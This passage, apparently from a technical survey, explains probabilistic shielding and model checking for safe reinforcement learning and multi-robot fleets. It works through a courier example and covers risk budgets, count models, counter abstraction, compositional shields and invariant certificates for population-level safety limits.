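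Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold". As in Pranger's earlier example, this is true of each action separately, but not of the whole run unless the threshold is zero. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with a small model in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, each with a safe road and a shortcut that has a crash probability of 0.1. After the second junction is a final stretch where the crash probability is also 0.1, and the limit for the whole trip is 0.2. At either junction, the risk of the shortcut is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield allows it. A robot that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

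A per-action shield can still be useful if the engineer checks the shielded controller. The trained controller and its shield form a single policy, so the usual procedure gives the probability of a crash over the whole run.

### Shields that limit the whole run

To keep the whole run within the limit, a shield must account for the risks the controller has already taken. But even with memory, no shield can guarantee the limit for every controller and also leave every safe controller alone. Heck and colleagues prove this with a fork that sends a robot left or right with equal probability. On each side, the robot can take a safe action or one that certainly ends in a crash, and the limit on the crash probability is 0.5. A controller that takes the fatal action on only one side, left or right, is safe, so a shield that leaves every safe controller alone must allow the fatal action on both sides.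 A controller that always takes it then crashes with probability one.

The shield therefore has to favour some safe controllers over others. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then add decisions that the controller has tried to make, each with the history that led to it, to the allowed set one at a time. After each addition, a program computes the highest crash probability that any controller could now reach, and removes the decision if that probability exceeds the limit. The shield can learn in this way while the controller operates, but it may change only between runs, because changing it during a run can break the guarantee.

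The table shows results for controllers trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Per-action shield | Shield that learns between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% |
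| Drone delivery, small grid, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
| Drone delivery, large grid, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% |

The per-action shield broke the limit in two of these four cases, once by a factor of almost 48. On the large grid, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the new shield. But its threshold is hard to tune, and the user cannot tell from the threshold alone which outcome to expect.

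The new shield needs more computation and memory, but it still made at least 700 decisions a second on models with up to 87,000 states, which is fast enough for most robots, and used less than 500 megabytes. It also needs data. A version built from recorded decisions usually needed about 40,000 steps before the share of actions it allowed came close to its maximum.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead adds a risk budget to the state, which is the highest crash probability still permitted from that point. With each decision, the controller also chooses a budget for every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget, and each must be at least the lowest crash probability achievable from its state.

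At the first junction, the robot's budget is 0.2. If it takes the shortcut, the possible crash uses 0.1, which leaves a budget of at most 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, at the second junction. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. A robot that takes the safe road first keeps its full budget and may use the second shortcut.

The method also lets the policy choose actions at random. The courier starts with a budget of 0.05 and can take *short* with any probability up to 3/7, so the learner can find the linear program's optimum, which a per-action shield rules out. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in this extended model meets the limit during and after training, and that the best of them earns close to the highest reward of any safe policy. The proof requires known transition probabilities for the safety-relevant part of the system and an upper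 bound on each state's minimum risk. A sound method such as interval iteration can supply that bound.

*SC2* extends this idea to nested requirements by keeping a separate budget for each temporal property in the formula. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on tasks including a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 states. They kept the model manageable by leaving out the coins, which affect the reward but not safety.

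### Uncertain models and several agents

All of these guarantees depend on the shield's model. A courier that uses its whole risk budget has no more margin for error than the optimised policy without a shield.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities while the controller explores and use these estimates to recompute the shield. The designer has to decide how often to recompute it and how much risk to accept early on, when the estimates are poor.

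Other methods learn the risk directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that judged single steps, and the controller performed the task equally well. *ProSh* (2025) combines a risk budget with a learned risk estimate, but its guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. These methods remove the need for a complete model, but the engineer still has to verify the learned estimate.

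When other agents are present, a shield can assume that they behave as badly as possible. TempestPy does this by computing the risks in a stochastic game. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. A robot with a shield that allowed no risk quickly learned to do this, while one without a shield never learned to avoid the adversary.

This assumption can be too strict. In the earlier example of a person who may walk onto the courier's detour, both routes exceed the threshold of 0.05 in the worst case. The shield then chooses the long route because it is less risky, even if people almost never walk there.

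If the designer controls all the agents, they can share one central shield or have one each. A central shield can coordinate the agents, but its model has to cover every combination of their states. Separate shields can each rely on limits that the others enforce, which keeps the individual models smaller.

### A decision procedure

An engineer can choose a method by working through these steps:

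1. Try to build a model of at least the safety-relevant part of the system. If this is impossible, use constrained learning or a learned shield, and estimate the crash probability from simulated runs. The result is then a statistical estimate for one policy in one simulator.
2. Compute the minimum crash probability in the model. If it is above the limit, change the system or the limit, because no controller can pass.
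3. If a controller already exists, check it. If it passes with enough margin for the errors in the model, synthesis is unnecessary. If it fails, use the most likely paths to a crash to guide retraining, or add a shield and check the combination.
4. If no controller exists and the model is small enough, solve the linear program with a safety margin. Then check the policy on a more detailed model and for requirements that the program left out.
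5. If the costs are unknown or the controller needs inputs such as camera images, train it behind a shield or within a verified set of policies.

The choice in steps 3 to 5 also depends on what the engineer must guarantee:

| Guarantee needed | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The crash probability of a whole run, calculated before it starts, is within the limit | Linear program, or a shield with a risk budget |
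| The limit also holds during training | Shield with a risk budget, or a verified set of policies |
| No single action has a risk above a threshold | Per-action shield |
| A crash is impossible | Per-action shield with a threshold of zero, if the minimum crash probability is zero |
| A nested temporal requirement holds | Check of the finished policy, or the method in *SC2* |
| The limit holds however other agents behave | Linear program or check with their worst behaviour in the model, or a shield based on a stochastic game |

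The courier example has a model but no controller yet, and the minimum crash probability is 0.0125. If the limit only has to hold before the robot draws its route, the engineer can use the linear program with the earlier safety margin. If the customer wants the limit to hold after the draw as well, a per-action shield with a threshold of 0.05 leaves only the long route, which raises the average from 1.88 to 2.25 steps.

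## Why many agents defeat exhaustive checking, and what reduces the model

A company may run 100 couriers instead of one. If they never affect one another, one check is enough for the whole fleet. Each courier on the long route crashes with probability 0.0125, so the probability that at least one of the 100 crashes is 1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰, or about 0.72. If the limit of 0.05 applies to the fleet, the company can send out at most four couriers, whose combined crash probability is 0.049. With 100, each courier would need a crash probability of about 0.0005, far below the lowest that any policy in the model can achieve.

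Multiplying is correct only if the crashes are independent. In the earlier example of the icy short route, every courier crashes on an icy day and none on any other day. If 100 couriers take that route on the same day, the probability of at least one crash is 0.10, but multiplication gives almost one. When the couriers share a cause such as the weather, the engineer can combine their results separately for each kind of weather and then average. When the dependence is unknown, the sum of the individual probabilities is an upper bound. This sum is 0.05 for four couriers but 1.25 for 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed one.

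### When couriers get in each other's way

Suppose the detour is narrow, and two couriers there at the same time block each other's view. On each step, each of them then crashes with probability 0.04, arrives with probability 0.76 and stays with probability 0.20. A courier alone on the detour keeps the original numbers. Starting with both on the detour, one step has four possible results:

- At least one courier crashes, with probability 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784.
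- One arrives and the other stays, with probability 2 × 0.76 × 0.20 = 0.304. The remaining courier later crashes with probability 0.0125.
- Both stay, with probability 0.04, and the situation repeats.
- Both arrive, with probability 0.5776.

If x is the probability that at least one courier ever crashes, then x = 0.0784 + 0.304 × 0.0125 + 0.04x, so x is about 0.086. If the two couriers did not affect each other, their combined crash probability would be 0.025. Checking one courier alone cannot find this risk, because it depends on where the other courier is.

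The model therefore has to record the states of both couriers together, and the set of all combinations is the joint state space. If each of n agents has k local states, there are kⁿ joint states. A courier has four local states, so each additional courier multiplies the number of joint states by four. The number of joint choices also grows exponentially, and 100 couriers at *start* have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of *short* and *long*. Marzari and colleagues give this exponential growth as one reason why verifying multi-agent policies remains an open challenge.

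### Counting agents instead of naming them

In the calculation above, it did not matter which of the two couriers arrived first. A count model uses this by recording only how many agents are in each local state. The number of ways to distribute n identical agents over k local states is the binomial coefficient

C(n + k − 1, k − 1).

For 100 couriers with four local states, this is 103 × 102 × 101 ÷ 6 = 176,851.

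| Local states | Agents | Joint states | States in the count model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 286 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 176,851 |
| 36 | 3 | 46,656 | 8,436 |
| 36 | 20 | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The last two rows could describe robots on a 6 by 6 grid. The count model grows slowly with the number of agents when each agent has few local states. When there are many local states, most agents are in different ones, so counting reduces the model much less, and 20 robots on this grid are still far too many to check exhaustively.

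A solver that handles 100 million states, like the formally verified one described earlier, could check 13 couriers with joint states and 841 with counts. For robots on the 6 by 6 grid, counting would raise the maximum only from five to seven. These limits are based only on the number of states. A count model can also have many transitions, because 100 couriers on the detour can split between arriving, crashing and staying in 5,151 ways in one step.

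The count model gives exactly the same probabilities as the joint model under two conditions. All agents must follow the same rules, with probabilities that depend only on the counts, and the requirement must not single out an agent. Relaxing either condition makes the model larger. To compute the crash probability of one particular courier, the engineer tracks that courier separately and counts the other 99, which takes 4 × 171,700 = 686,800 states. If the fleet has 50 couriers of each of two types, the model needs separate counts for each type and has about 549 million states. If all 100 couriers are different, the count model is as large as the joint model.

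Counting also simplifies the choice of actions. A central dispatcher with 100 identical couriers at *start* only has to decide how many take the short route, which leaves 101 options instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

A version that needs less computation removes the randomness as well. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher modelled swarms of 100 to 500 robots that search for food, carry it to a nest and rest. At each step, the model moves the expected number of robots from one activity to the next, rounded to a whole number. This was enough to study the swarm's energy supply, which shrank when the probability of finding food was below 0.5.

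However, rounding can hide rare events. If 40 couriers take the long route independently, the expected number of crashes in their first step on the detour is 0.4, which rounds to zero. About eight couriers remain after that step, and their expected number of crashes also rounds to zero. The rounded model therefore predicts no crashes, although the true probability of at least one is about 0.40.

The probabilities from such a model need careful reading. Konur and colleagues report a probability of 0.59 that the swarm's energy stays at or above its starting level after 2,000 seconds. Their query covered many swarm sizes and every food probability from zero to one in steps of 0.01. The result therefore seems to be the share of these settings in which the swarm succeeds, not the chance of success for any particular swarm. Mean-field limits, which the next section covers, give this kind of averaging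 a firmer basis.

### Where exhaustive checks have stopped

Published experiments without such reductions have been limited to small teams. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) reports that probabilistic model checking of swarms was feasible only for fewer than four robots when each robot's model stayed close to its actual controller.

*An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) describes a task in which agents collect six flags while avoiding security cameras. The model has about 15,000 states for one agent and 820 million for three. These sizes would be explained if all agents shared the 64 combinations of collected and uncollected flags and each agent had about 234 states of its own, since 64 × 234 = 14,976 and 64 × 234³ ≈ 820 million. In that case,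 each additional agent would multiply the number of states by 234, and a fourth would bring it to about 190 billion.

The largest team appears in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025), which examines games where trained agents take turns. A variable in the state records whose turn it is, and a small program passes the state to that agent's network, so the group acts as a single policy. In the test with the most agents, each agent chooses on its turn between two slot machines, one riskier than the other, and tries to stay in the game.

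Gross first left all choices open and computed the highest probability that agent 1 loses. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, this worked for up to 23 agents, where the model had 100.7 million states, but failed for 24. When the trained networks made the choices, the check worked for more than 100 agents.

### When fixing the policies helps

The first check covers every way of playing the game, while the second covers only one set of trained networks. The second was also easy because this particular game had hardly any randomness left once the networks had chosen. The induced chain had only 50 states with 25 agents and 100 states with 100 agents, and almost every state had a single successor. The check took 5 seconds for 25 agents and almost five minutes for 100, with most of the time spent running the networks.

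Even when every agent's policy is fixed, the environment is still random, so the joint chain can be enormous. For example, when a hundred couriers that always take the long route are all on the detour, each can arrive, crash or stay, so there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible next joint states. It also helps that Gross's agents take turns, because only one of them can cause a random event at each step.

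Gross's version of a Pokémon battle has more randomness, since attacks can fail and damage varies. For a whole battle, checking the full MDP ran out of memory, and checking with fixed policies did not finish in 24 hours. Near the end of a battle, with 20 health points and one healing potion left, checking the full MDP still ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. The chain induced by the fixed policies had only 6,720 states, and checking it took less than seven minutes.

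In a smaller test, three agents collected coins on a 4 by 4 grid, and the program computed a collision probability of 0.36. As in the first version of COOL-MC, the program followed only each network's most likely action.

Schupp and colleagues found a similar contrast in a swarm model without probabilities. Each robot has a clock and flashes a light when the clock reaches a threshold. The flash pushes the other robots' clocks forward, so that after enough flashes they should all flash together. With exact starting times, the program verified this for 280 robots in under four minutes. When each clock could start anywhere in an interval one hundredth of a cycle long, the program failed to verify even three robots within its one-minute limit. With exact starting times, nearly every state had only one possible successor, while the intervals allowed many different orders of flashes.

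### Symmetries of the world

Counting works because exchanging two identical agents changes nothing. For n agents, this reduces the number of states by at most a factor of n!, which is only six for three robots. Small teams in large spaces therefore need a different kind of symmetry reduction.

*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2019) uses symmetries of the grid to reduce the model. If a whole swarm moves two cells north or makes a quarter turn, the robots' positions relative to one another stay the same. The model therefore records the positions and directions of the other robots relative to one reference robot. When the reference robot moves north, the model moves all the others south instead. On an 8 by 8 grid with four directions, this can reduce the number of states by a factor of up to 8 × 8 × 4 = 256.

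They tested the idea on the Alpha algorithm, which keeps robots within wireless range of one another by making a robot turn back when it has lost too many connections. They checked whether all robots would eventually be connected, using a model without probabilities on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. For three robots on a 6 by 6 grid, the relative model reduced the time from almost ten hours to seven minutes. The largest grid the checker could handle with three robots grew from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16.

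Even with the relative model, the checker did not finish for four robots within five days. The method removes one robot's position and direction from the state, but each additional robot multiplies the number of states by as much as before. The method also requires a world that looks the same from every position, such as a grid whose opposite edges join. If there were a fixed charging station, the state would have to include the station's position relative to the reference robot, and most of the reduction would be lost.

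### One result for any number of agents

An operator may not know how many robots will be in use, or may add some later. Parameterised verification looks for a single result that holds for every team size. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) does this for swarms modelled without probabilities, including swarms that run the Alpha algorithm. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano) extends the approach to probabilistic swarms and presents a tool built on PRISM.

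Their method, counter abstraction, is even coarser than a count model. For most agents it records only which local states contain at least one agent. For an upper limit on a probability, it works as follows:

1. Track the environment and any agents that the requirement names exactly.
2. For all other agents, record only the set of occupied local states.
3. When one of these agents moves, its old state may now be empty or may still contain others. Since the model does not know the number, treat this as an open choice.
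4. Compute the maximum probability over all choices. Every run of a real team corresponds to some sequence of choices in this model, so the maximum is an upper bound for teams of any larger size.
5. If the bound meets the limit, check the few smallest teams individually. If it does not, return "fail", which means that the method has no answer.

Four local states form only 15 non-empty sets, whether there are 100 couriers or a million. But the number of sets roughly doubles with each additional local state, so robots on the 6 by 6 grid could have almost 69 billion. Lomuscio and Pirovano acknowledge that this growth makes the method intractable for more complex agents. The general problem is undecidable, so no method could always give an answer.

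An agent can also only act alone, act together with the environment, or take part in an action that all agents perform at once. There can be several types of agent, but the number of types must be fixed.

Some requirements have no useful bound that holds for all team sizes. As a fleet of independent couriers grows, the probability of at least one crash approaches one. Lomuscio and Pirovano found this effect with robots that move along a track and should stop in a target area. Some have noisy position sensors, and the first of these to stop signals the robots without sensors to stop too. With more sensors, a wrong reading is more likely to stop the others too early, so the bound on the probability that a robot without a sensor stops outside the target area was one. They also built exact models to get figures for particular team sizes. The largest, with seven sensor-equipped robots, had 15.7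 million states and took about 16 minutes to build and check.

Limiting the number of steps can produce tighter bounds. In a food-gathering swarm of any size, the probability that a robot delivers food in fewer than four steps is at most 0.25. For fewer than 16 steps, the lowest upper bound the method confirmed among those tested was 0.99. However, a step in this model is usually one action by one robot. A large swarm performs many actions at about the same time, so four steps take much less real time than in a small swarm. An engineer who needs a deadline in seconds therefore cannot use these bounds directly.

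The largest abstract model, of radio transmitters whose channels an attacker tries to jam, had almost 1.1 million states. The tool built and checked it in less than five minutes.

### Dividing the requirement among the agents

Another approach gives each agent its own requirement and checks the agents separately. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the check of one agent may assume that others meet their requirements. The simplest rule puts the agents in order. The first must meet its requirement without assumptions, and the check of each later agent may assume only that earlier agents meet theirs.

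*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses this rule to compute shields for a line of ten cars. The front car drives freely, and each of the others chooses its acceleration once a second. The gaps between cars must stay above zero and below 200 metres.

The first specification required each car only to keep its distance from the car in front. No shield could guarantee this for most of the cars, because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. After a collision, both cars stand still, and the one that was hit cannot move away if the car in front reverses. The revised specification lets each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the guarantees can be proved one after another from back to front.

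Each shield depends only on the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. If speeds come in steps of two metres per second and gaps in whole metres, one shield must cover about 51,000 combinations, while a model of all ten cars would have about 5 × 10³². In two case studies, the method cut computation time from hours to seconds, and the finished shields did not need to communicate.

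The engineer must supply suitable guarantees, and the method requires absolute safety. It treats every transition with positive probability as possible, however unlikely. A courier that always has some chance of crashing would therefore have no shield. An engineer can extend the idea to probabilities by dividing the permitted risk among the robots. Suppose ten robots each break their guarantee with probability at most 0.005, as long as all the others have kept theirs up to that point. If any robot fails, one must fail first, so the probability of any failure is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. This bound can be much higher than the true probability, but the engineer can compute it without building the joint model.

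Checking each agent separately can also forbid useful cooperation. Suppose two robots are at a narrow door, an example adapted from *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026). Each can enter or wait, and the only unsafe combination is that both enter. If each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must wait forever, but the first can enter safely if the second promises to wait.

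Adalat and colleagues call a set of such promises, one for each agent, a contract. Their method checks the whole contract at once, so two agents may rely on each other's promises, which the ordered rule does not allow. It searches a finite list of possible promises for safe contracts. During training, a learning algorithm selects the contract that earns the team the highest reward.

At run time, each agent needs only its own shield. The check beforehand still uses a model of the whole environment, although the engineer can first remove details that do not affect safety. The method therefore reduces the state space less than the ordered rule does, but it allows more cooperation.

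### Leaving out detail

El Mqirmi and colleagues kept all the agents in one model but made it coarser. In the flag task, an abstract state describes, for example, which rooms the agents are in, and an abstract action stands for a whole sequence of moves. Storm then checks whether policies for the abstract model meet limits such as keeping the probability that agent 1 is caught below 0.15. During training, a shield keeps the agents to a policy that passed this check.

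The abstract model must not understate the risk. On the way from one hall to a room, a camera detects an agent with probability 0.18, 0.12 or 0.06, depending on how well the agent hides. For safety requirements, the abstract model uses 0.18, so the check overstates the risk for an agent that hides better. The engineer needs to know the layout and the range of detection probabilities in advance. Requirements with step limits do not carry over to the real task, because one abstract action can take many real steps.

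### Compressed storage

A model checker can also keep every joint state but store them more compactly. A symbolic model checker describes whole sets of states with binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions that store identical parts only once, whereas an explicit one stores states one by one. For example, there are 3¹⁰⁰ joint states in which none of 100 couriers has crashed. If two bits encode each courier's state, a diagram needs only about 200 questions to describe this set, two for each courier.

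Antuña and colleagues note that building the diagrams takes time and memory before the check begins. Models with little regular structure compress poorly, and the order of the questions can greatly affect the size of the diagram. Couriers that interact may also have a different crash probability in nearly every joint state, which leaves few identical parts to share.

Konur and colleagues wrote that PRISM could analyse models with up to 10¹⁰ states, a hundred times as many as in Gross's largest model. If each courier has four local states, however, this hundredfold increase would raise the maximum number of couriers only from 13 to 16.

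### Simulation and tests with real robots

Simulation avoids building the joint state space. Once the policies are fixed, the number of runs calculated earlier is enough for any number of agents, although each run takes longer with more agents. Exhaustive checks of small teams can complement simulation. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, by Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, applies both exhaustive and statistical model checking to flying vehicles that search for a target using rules based on ant behaviour.

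Exhaustive checking is also harder when each agent in a team sees only part of the world. Such agents often use recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The joint state then has to include every agent's memory, usually a long list of continuous numbers. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a tool for verifying recurrent policies, aimed at problems too large for exact solvers. In its multi-agent tests, agents push a box to a goal together.

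A simulator can differ from the real world just as a model can. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five robots that carry items in a cloakroom and must stay away from its fire exit. They built count models with data from 1,000 runs of a simple simulator and ten runs of a more realistic one. Checking these models in PRISM showed that the robots would break the rule, and five trials with physical robots confirmed this.

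However, the amount of time differed considerably. The table shows averages for 200-second trials, in which a buffer zone surrounds the forbidden zone.

| Situation | Realistic simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot is in the forbidden zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot is in the buffer zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Exactly one robot is in the buffer zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

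Ten simulated runs and five physical trials are too few for precise averages, but all three differences go in the same direction. If the rule had allowed an average of 60 seconds in the forbidden zone, the simulated swarm would have passed and the physical one would have failed.

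## Safety limits on how a population is distributed

The cloakroom rule limited where a swarm may be, and operators of large fleets often need similar rules. A warehouse might require that at most 10 per cent of its robots be in one corridor at any time. This differs from limiting a reachability probability. If the robots pass through the corridor a few at a time, every robot eventually enters it, so the reachability probability is one, but the corridor may never hold more than a tenth of the fleet. The two kinds of limit coincide for states that no robot can leave. For instance, the share of couriers in *crash* at time t is the share that have crashed by then.

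### Following the distribution step by step

Let μ_t(s) be the share of the fleet in state s at time t. For a single robot, the same number is the probability of being in s. Once the policy is fixed, each distribution determines the next:

μ_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s μ_t(s) · P_π(s, s′)

*MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this view with the usual one, in which an MDP generates random runs. When an MDP is viewed as transforming distributions, the starting distribution and the policy determine the whole sequence. For a finite fleet, the distributions give the average share in each state, and the actual shares vary around those averages.

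Suppose a fleet of couriers waits at *start*, and at most 10 per cent of the fleet may be on the detour at once. At each step, every waiting courier leaves on the long route with probability p and otherwise keeps waiting. If w is the share still waiting and d the share on the detour, one step changes them to

w′ = (1 − p)w

d′ = pw + 0.20d.

| Step | On the detour, p = 0.10 | On the detour, p = 0.09 |
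|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0900 |
| 2 | 0.1100 | 0.0999 |
| 3 | 0.1030 | 0.0945 |
| 4 | 0.0935 | 0.0867 |

With p = 0.10, the fleet exceeds the limit at the second step, because one fifth of the first group is still on the detour when new departures join it. With p = 0.09, the fleet stays just below the limit.

For a fixed policy and a fixed number of steps, the check multiplies the distribution by the transition matrix once per step. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one round of value iteration. The size of the matrix depends on the number of local states, not the number of couriers.

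### Limits with no time horizon

PCTL*, a logic that combines PCTL and LTL, can limit the share of the population in a given state at any particular step. For example, the formula `P<=0.1 [ X X "detour" ]` limits the share on the detour to 10% at the second step. A list of such formulas can cover any fixed number of steps, but a limit on all future steps would need an infinitely long list. Akshay and colleagues cite a proof that no finite PCTL* formula can express such a limit.

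The formula `P>=1 [ G P<=0.1 [ X "detour" ] ]` does not express the limit, although it appears to. It requires every courier, wherever it is, to have at most a 0.1 probability of being on the detour one step later. A courier already on the detour stays there with probability 0.20, so the formula is false for p = 0.09, even though that policy respects the limit.

A different logic would not remove the underlying difficulty, which comes from number theory. In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed weighted sum of a fixed number of earlier terms. The Fibonacci numbers are one example, and the detour share for p = 0.09 is another:

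d_{t+2} = 1.11 · d_{t+1} − 0.182 · d_t

The share of a fleet in any state of a Markov chain follows a linear recurrence, and so does the difference between that share and a constant. The Skolem problem is to decide whether any term of such a sequence is exactly zero, and the Positivity problem is to decide whether all terms are non-negative. As Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, it has been unknown for many decades whether an algorithm exists for either problem. The order of a sequence is the number of earlier terms used to compute each new one. According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026), algorithms for the Skolem problem are known only up to order 4.

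An algorithm that could always tell whether a state's share of the population ever equals exactly one quarter would solve the Skolem problem. One that could always tell whether a share stays at or below a limit forever would solve the Positivity problem, and therefore also the Skolem problem, which reduces to Positivity (*Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions*, 2026). Both results hold even for a Markov chain with one known starting distribution.

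Most practical cases are far easier than the worst one. For p = 0.09, the detour share is at most 0.127 × 0.91ᵗ, which is below 0.10 from the third step on, so only the first two steps need checking. The same approach works whenever the distribution converges and the long-run share is strictly below the limit. The hard cases are those in which the long-run share equals the limit and the actual share might approach it from above. An optimiser can produce such a case by keeping a corridor as full as the rules allow.

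The question also becomes easier if the operator may choose where the robots start. A fleet that starts in an equilibrium distribution keeps the same share of robots in each state forever, so for limits of this kind the operator only needs to find an equilibrium that satisfies them. Akshay and colleagues note that a polynomial-time method for this already existed, although it did not produce the policy.

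### Certificates for all future steps

Since no known algorithm answers the exact question in every case, Akshay and colleagues look for a proof that a given limit holds. Their certificate is an inductive invariant, which is a set I of distributions with three properties:

1. The starting distribution is in I.
2. Every distribution in I respects the limit.
3. If a distribution is in I, so is the one that follows it under the policy.

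The fleet then never leaves I and so never breaks the limit. The first candidate to try is the limit itself, and for the couriers it fails. If 90 per cent were waiting and 10 per cent were on the detour, the next detour share would be 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.101. The fleet never gets into that position, but an invariant has to exclude it explicitly. A second inequality does this:

d ≤ 0.10 and 0.09w + 0.20d ≤ 0.10

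It requires the limit to hold after the next step as well. Both inequalities hold at the start, when w = 1 and d = 0. After one step, the first holds because the second held before. The new left side of the second is 0.0999w + 0.04d, which is at most 0.0999 because w + d is at most 1, so the second still holds. The limit therefore holds forever. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe's algorithm, described earlier, would reject p = 0.09 because it accepts only decision rules that pass the first, stricter test.

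Akshay and colleagues automate the search for invariants that consist of affine inequalities, meaning bounds on weighted sums of the shares. The user chooses the number of inequalities, and a program treats their weights as unknowns. If the policy is not yet fixed, its action probabilities are unknowns too. The third property must hold for infinitely many distributions, which a solver cannot check one by one. Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, turns it into a finite problem: one inequality follows from others exactly when it is a sum of them with non-negative weights, apart from a non-negative constant. The last step of the couriers' proof has this form:

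0.10 − 0.0999w − 0.04d = 0.0999(1 − w − d) + 0.0599d + 0.0001

Every term on the right is non-negative, so the left side is as well. The solver has to find these weights along with the invariant and the policy, and because the unknowns multiply one another, its equations are no longer linear. On five small models, the program found an invariant and, where there were choices to make, a policy in ten seconds or less, although one model needed extra hints before its solving times were consistent.

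An invariant shows that a fleet avoids crowding, but not that it reaches its target. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second part to the certificate, a function R that assigns a number to each distribution. On the invariant, R must never be negative and must fall by at least one at every step until the fleet reaches its target. Since R cannot keep falling by at least one without becoming negative, the fleet must reach the target.

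If the couriers' target is that at least 90 per cent have finished their trips, by delivery or crash, then R = 125w + 12.5d works. Each step reduces R by 10.125w + 10d, which is more than one as long as more than 10 per cent of the fleet is waiting or on the detour. R starts at 125, so the certificate proves that the fleet reaches the target within 125 steps. Direct calculation gives 26 steps, which shows that the certificate's bound can be very loose.

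### Robot swarms on grids

The 2024 experiments used swarms on grids with obstacles. At some point at least 90 per cent of the robots had to be in the target cells, and until then no more than 10 per cent could be in the restricted cells at once. The table gives the total time to build and solve the constraints on an ordinary desktop computer. The solver had a time limit of ten minutes.

| Grid | Reachable states | Certificate for a given policy | Policy and certificate together |
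|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 4 | 7 | under 2 seconds | under 3 seconds |
| 3 by 5 | 11 | under 4 seconds | under 8 seconds |
| 5 by 4 | 15 | under 3 seconds | about 7 seconds |
| 8 by 8 | 32 | about 9 seconds | no result |
| 20 by 10 | 88 | about 70 seconds | no result |

The program also certified two Markov chains, one of insulin in the body and one of web page ranking, so it solved all seven verification tasks and three of the five synthesis tasks. The invariant needed only one affine inequality in every case. The results apply to swarms of any size, in the sense that the certificate concerns the share of robots in each state. A model of the joint states would have 88ⁿ states for n robots on the largest grid. However, a model with 88 local states is small, and the solver's running time sometimes differed by a factor of 10 or 100 between attempts at the same problem.

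The difference between the last two columns is a practical reason to obtain the policy another way, for example by linear programming, and use the solver only to certify it. The same program can certify a policy for a set of starting distributions, which is useful when the operator knows only roughly where the robots are.

### Where the search can fail

The proof rule is complete, because if a policy keeps the fleet within its limits, the set of all distributions the fleet passes through is an invariant. However, that set is usually infinite and may have no simple description. The program searches only for affine certificates. For policies that choose actions by the robot's state alone, it is guaranteed to find a policy and an affine certificate if both exist, provided the user allows enough inequalities and the solver has enough time. A policy may still be safe when the program finds no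 certificate.

Some limits also require policies with infinite memory. In an example from the 2023 paper, agents in state A either stay or move to B. Agents in B always move to C, and at each step half of those in C return to A while the rest stay. The fleet starts with three quarters in A and one quarter in B, and exactly one quarter must always be in B. The only solution is for agents in A to stay with probability 2/3 at the first step, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, approaching zero without reaching it. No policy with finite memory can produce this sequence.

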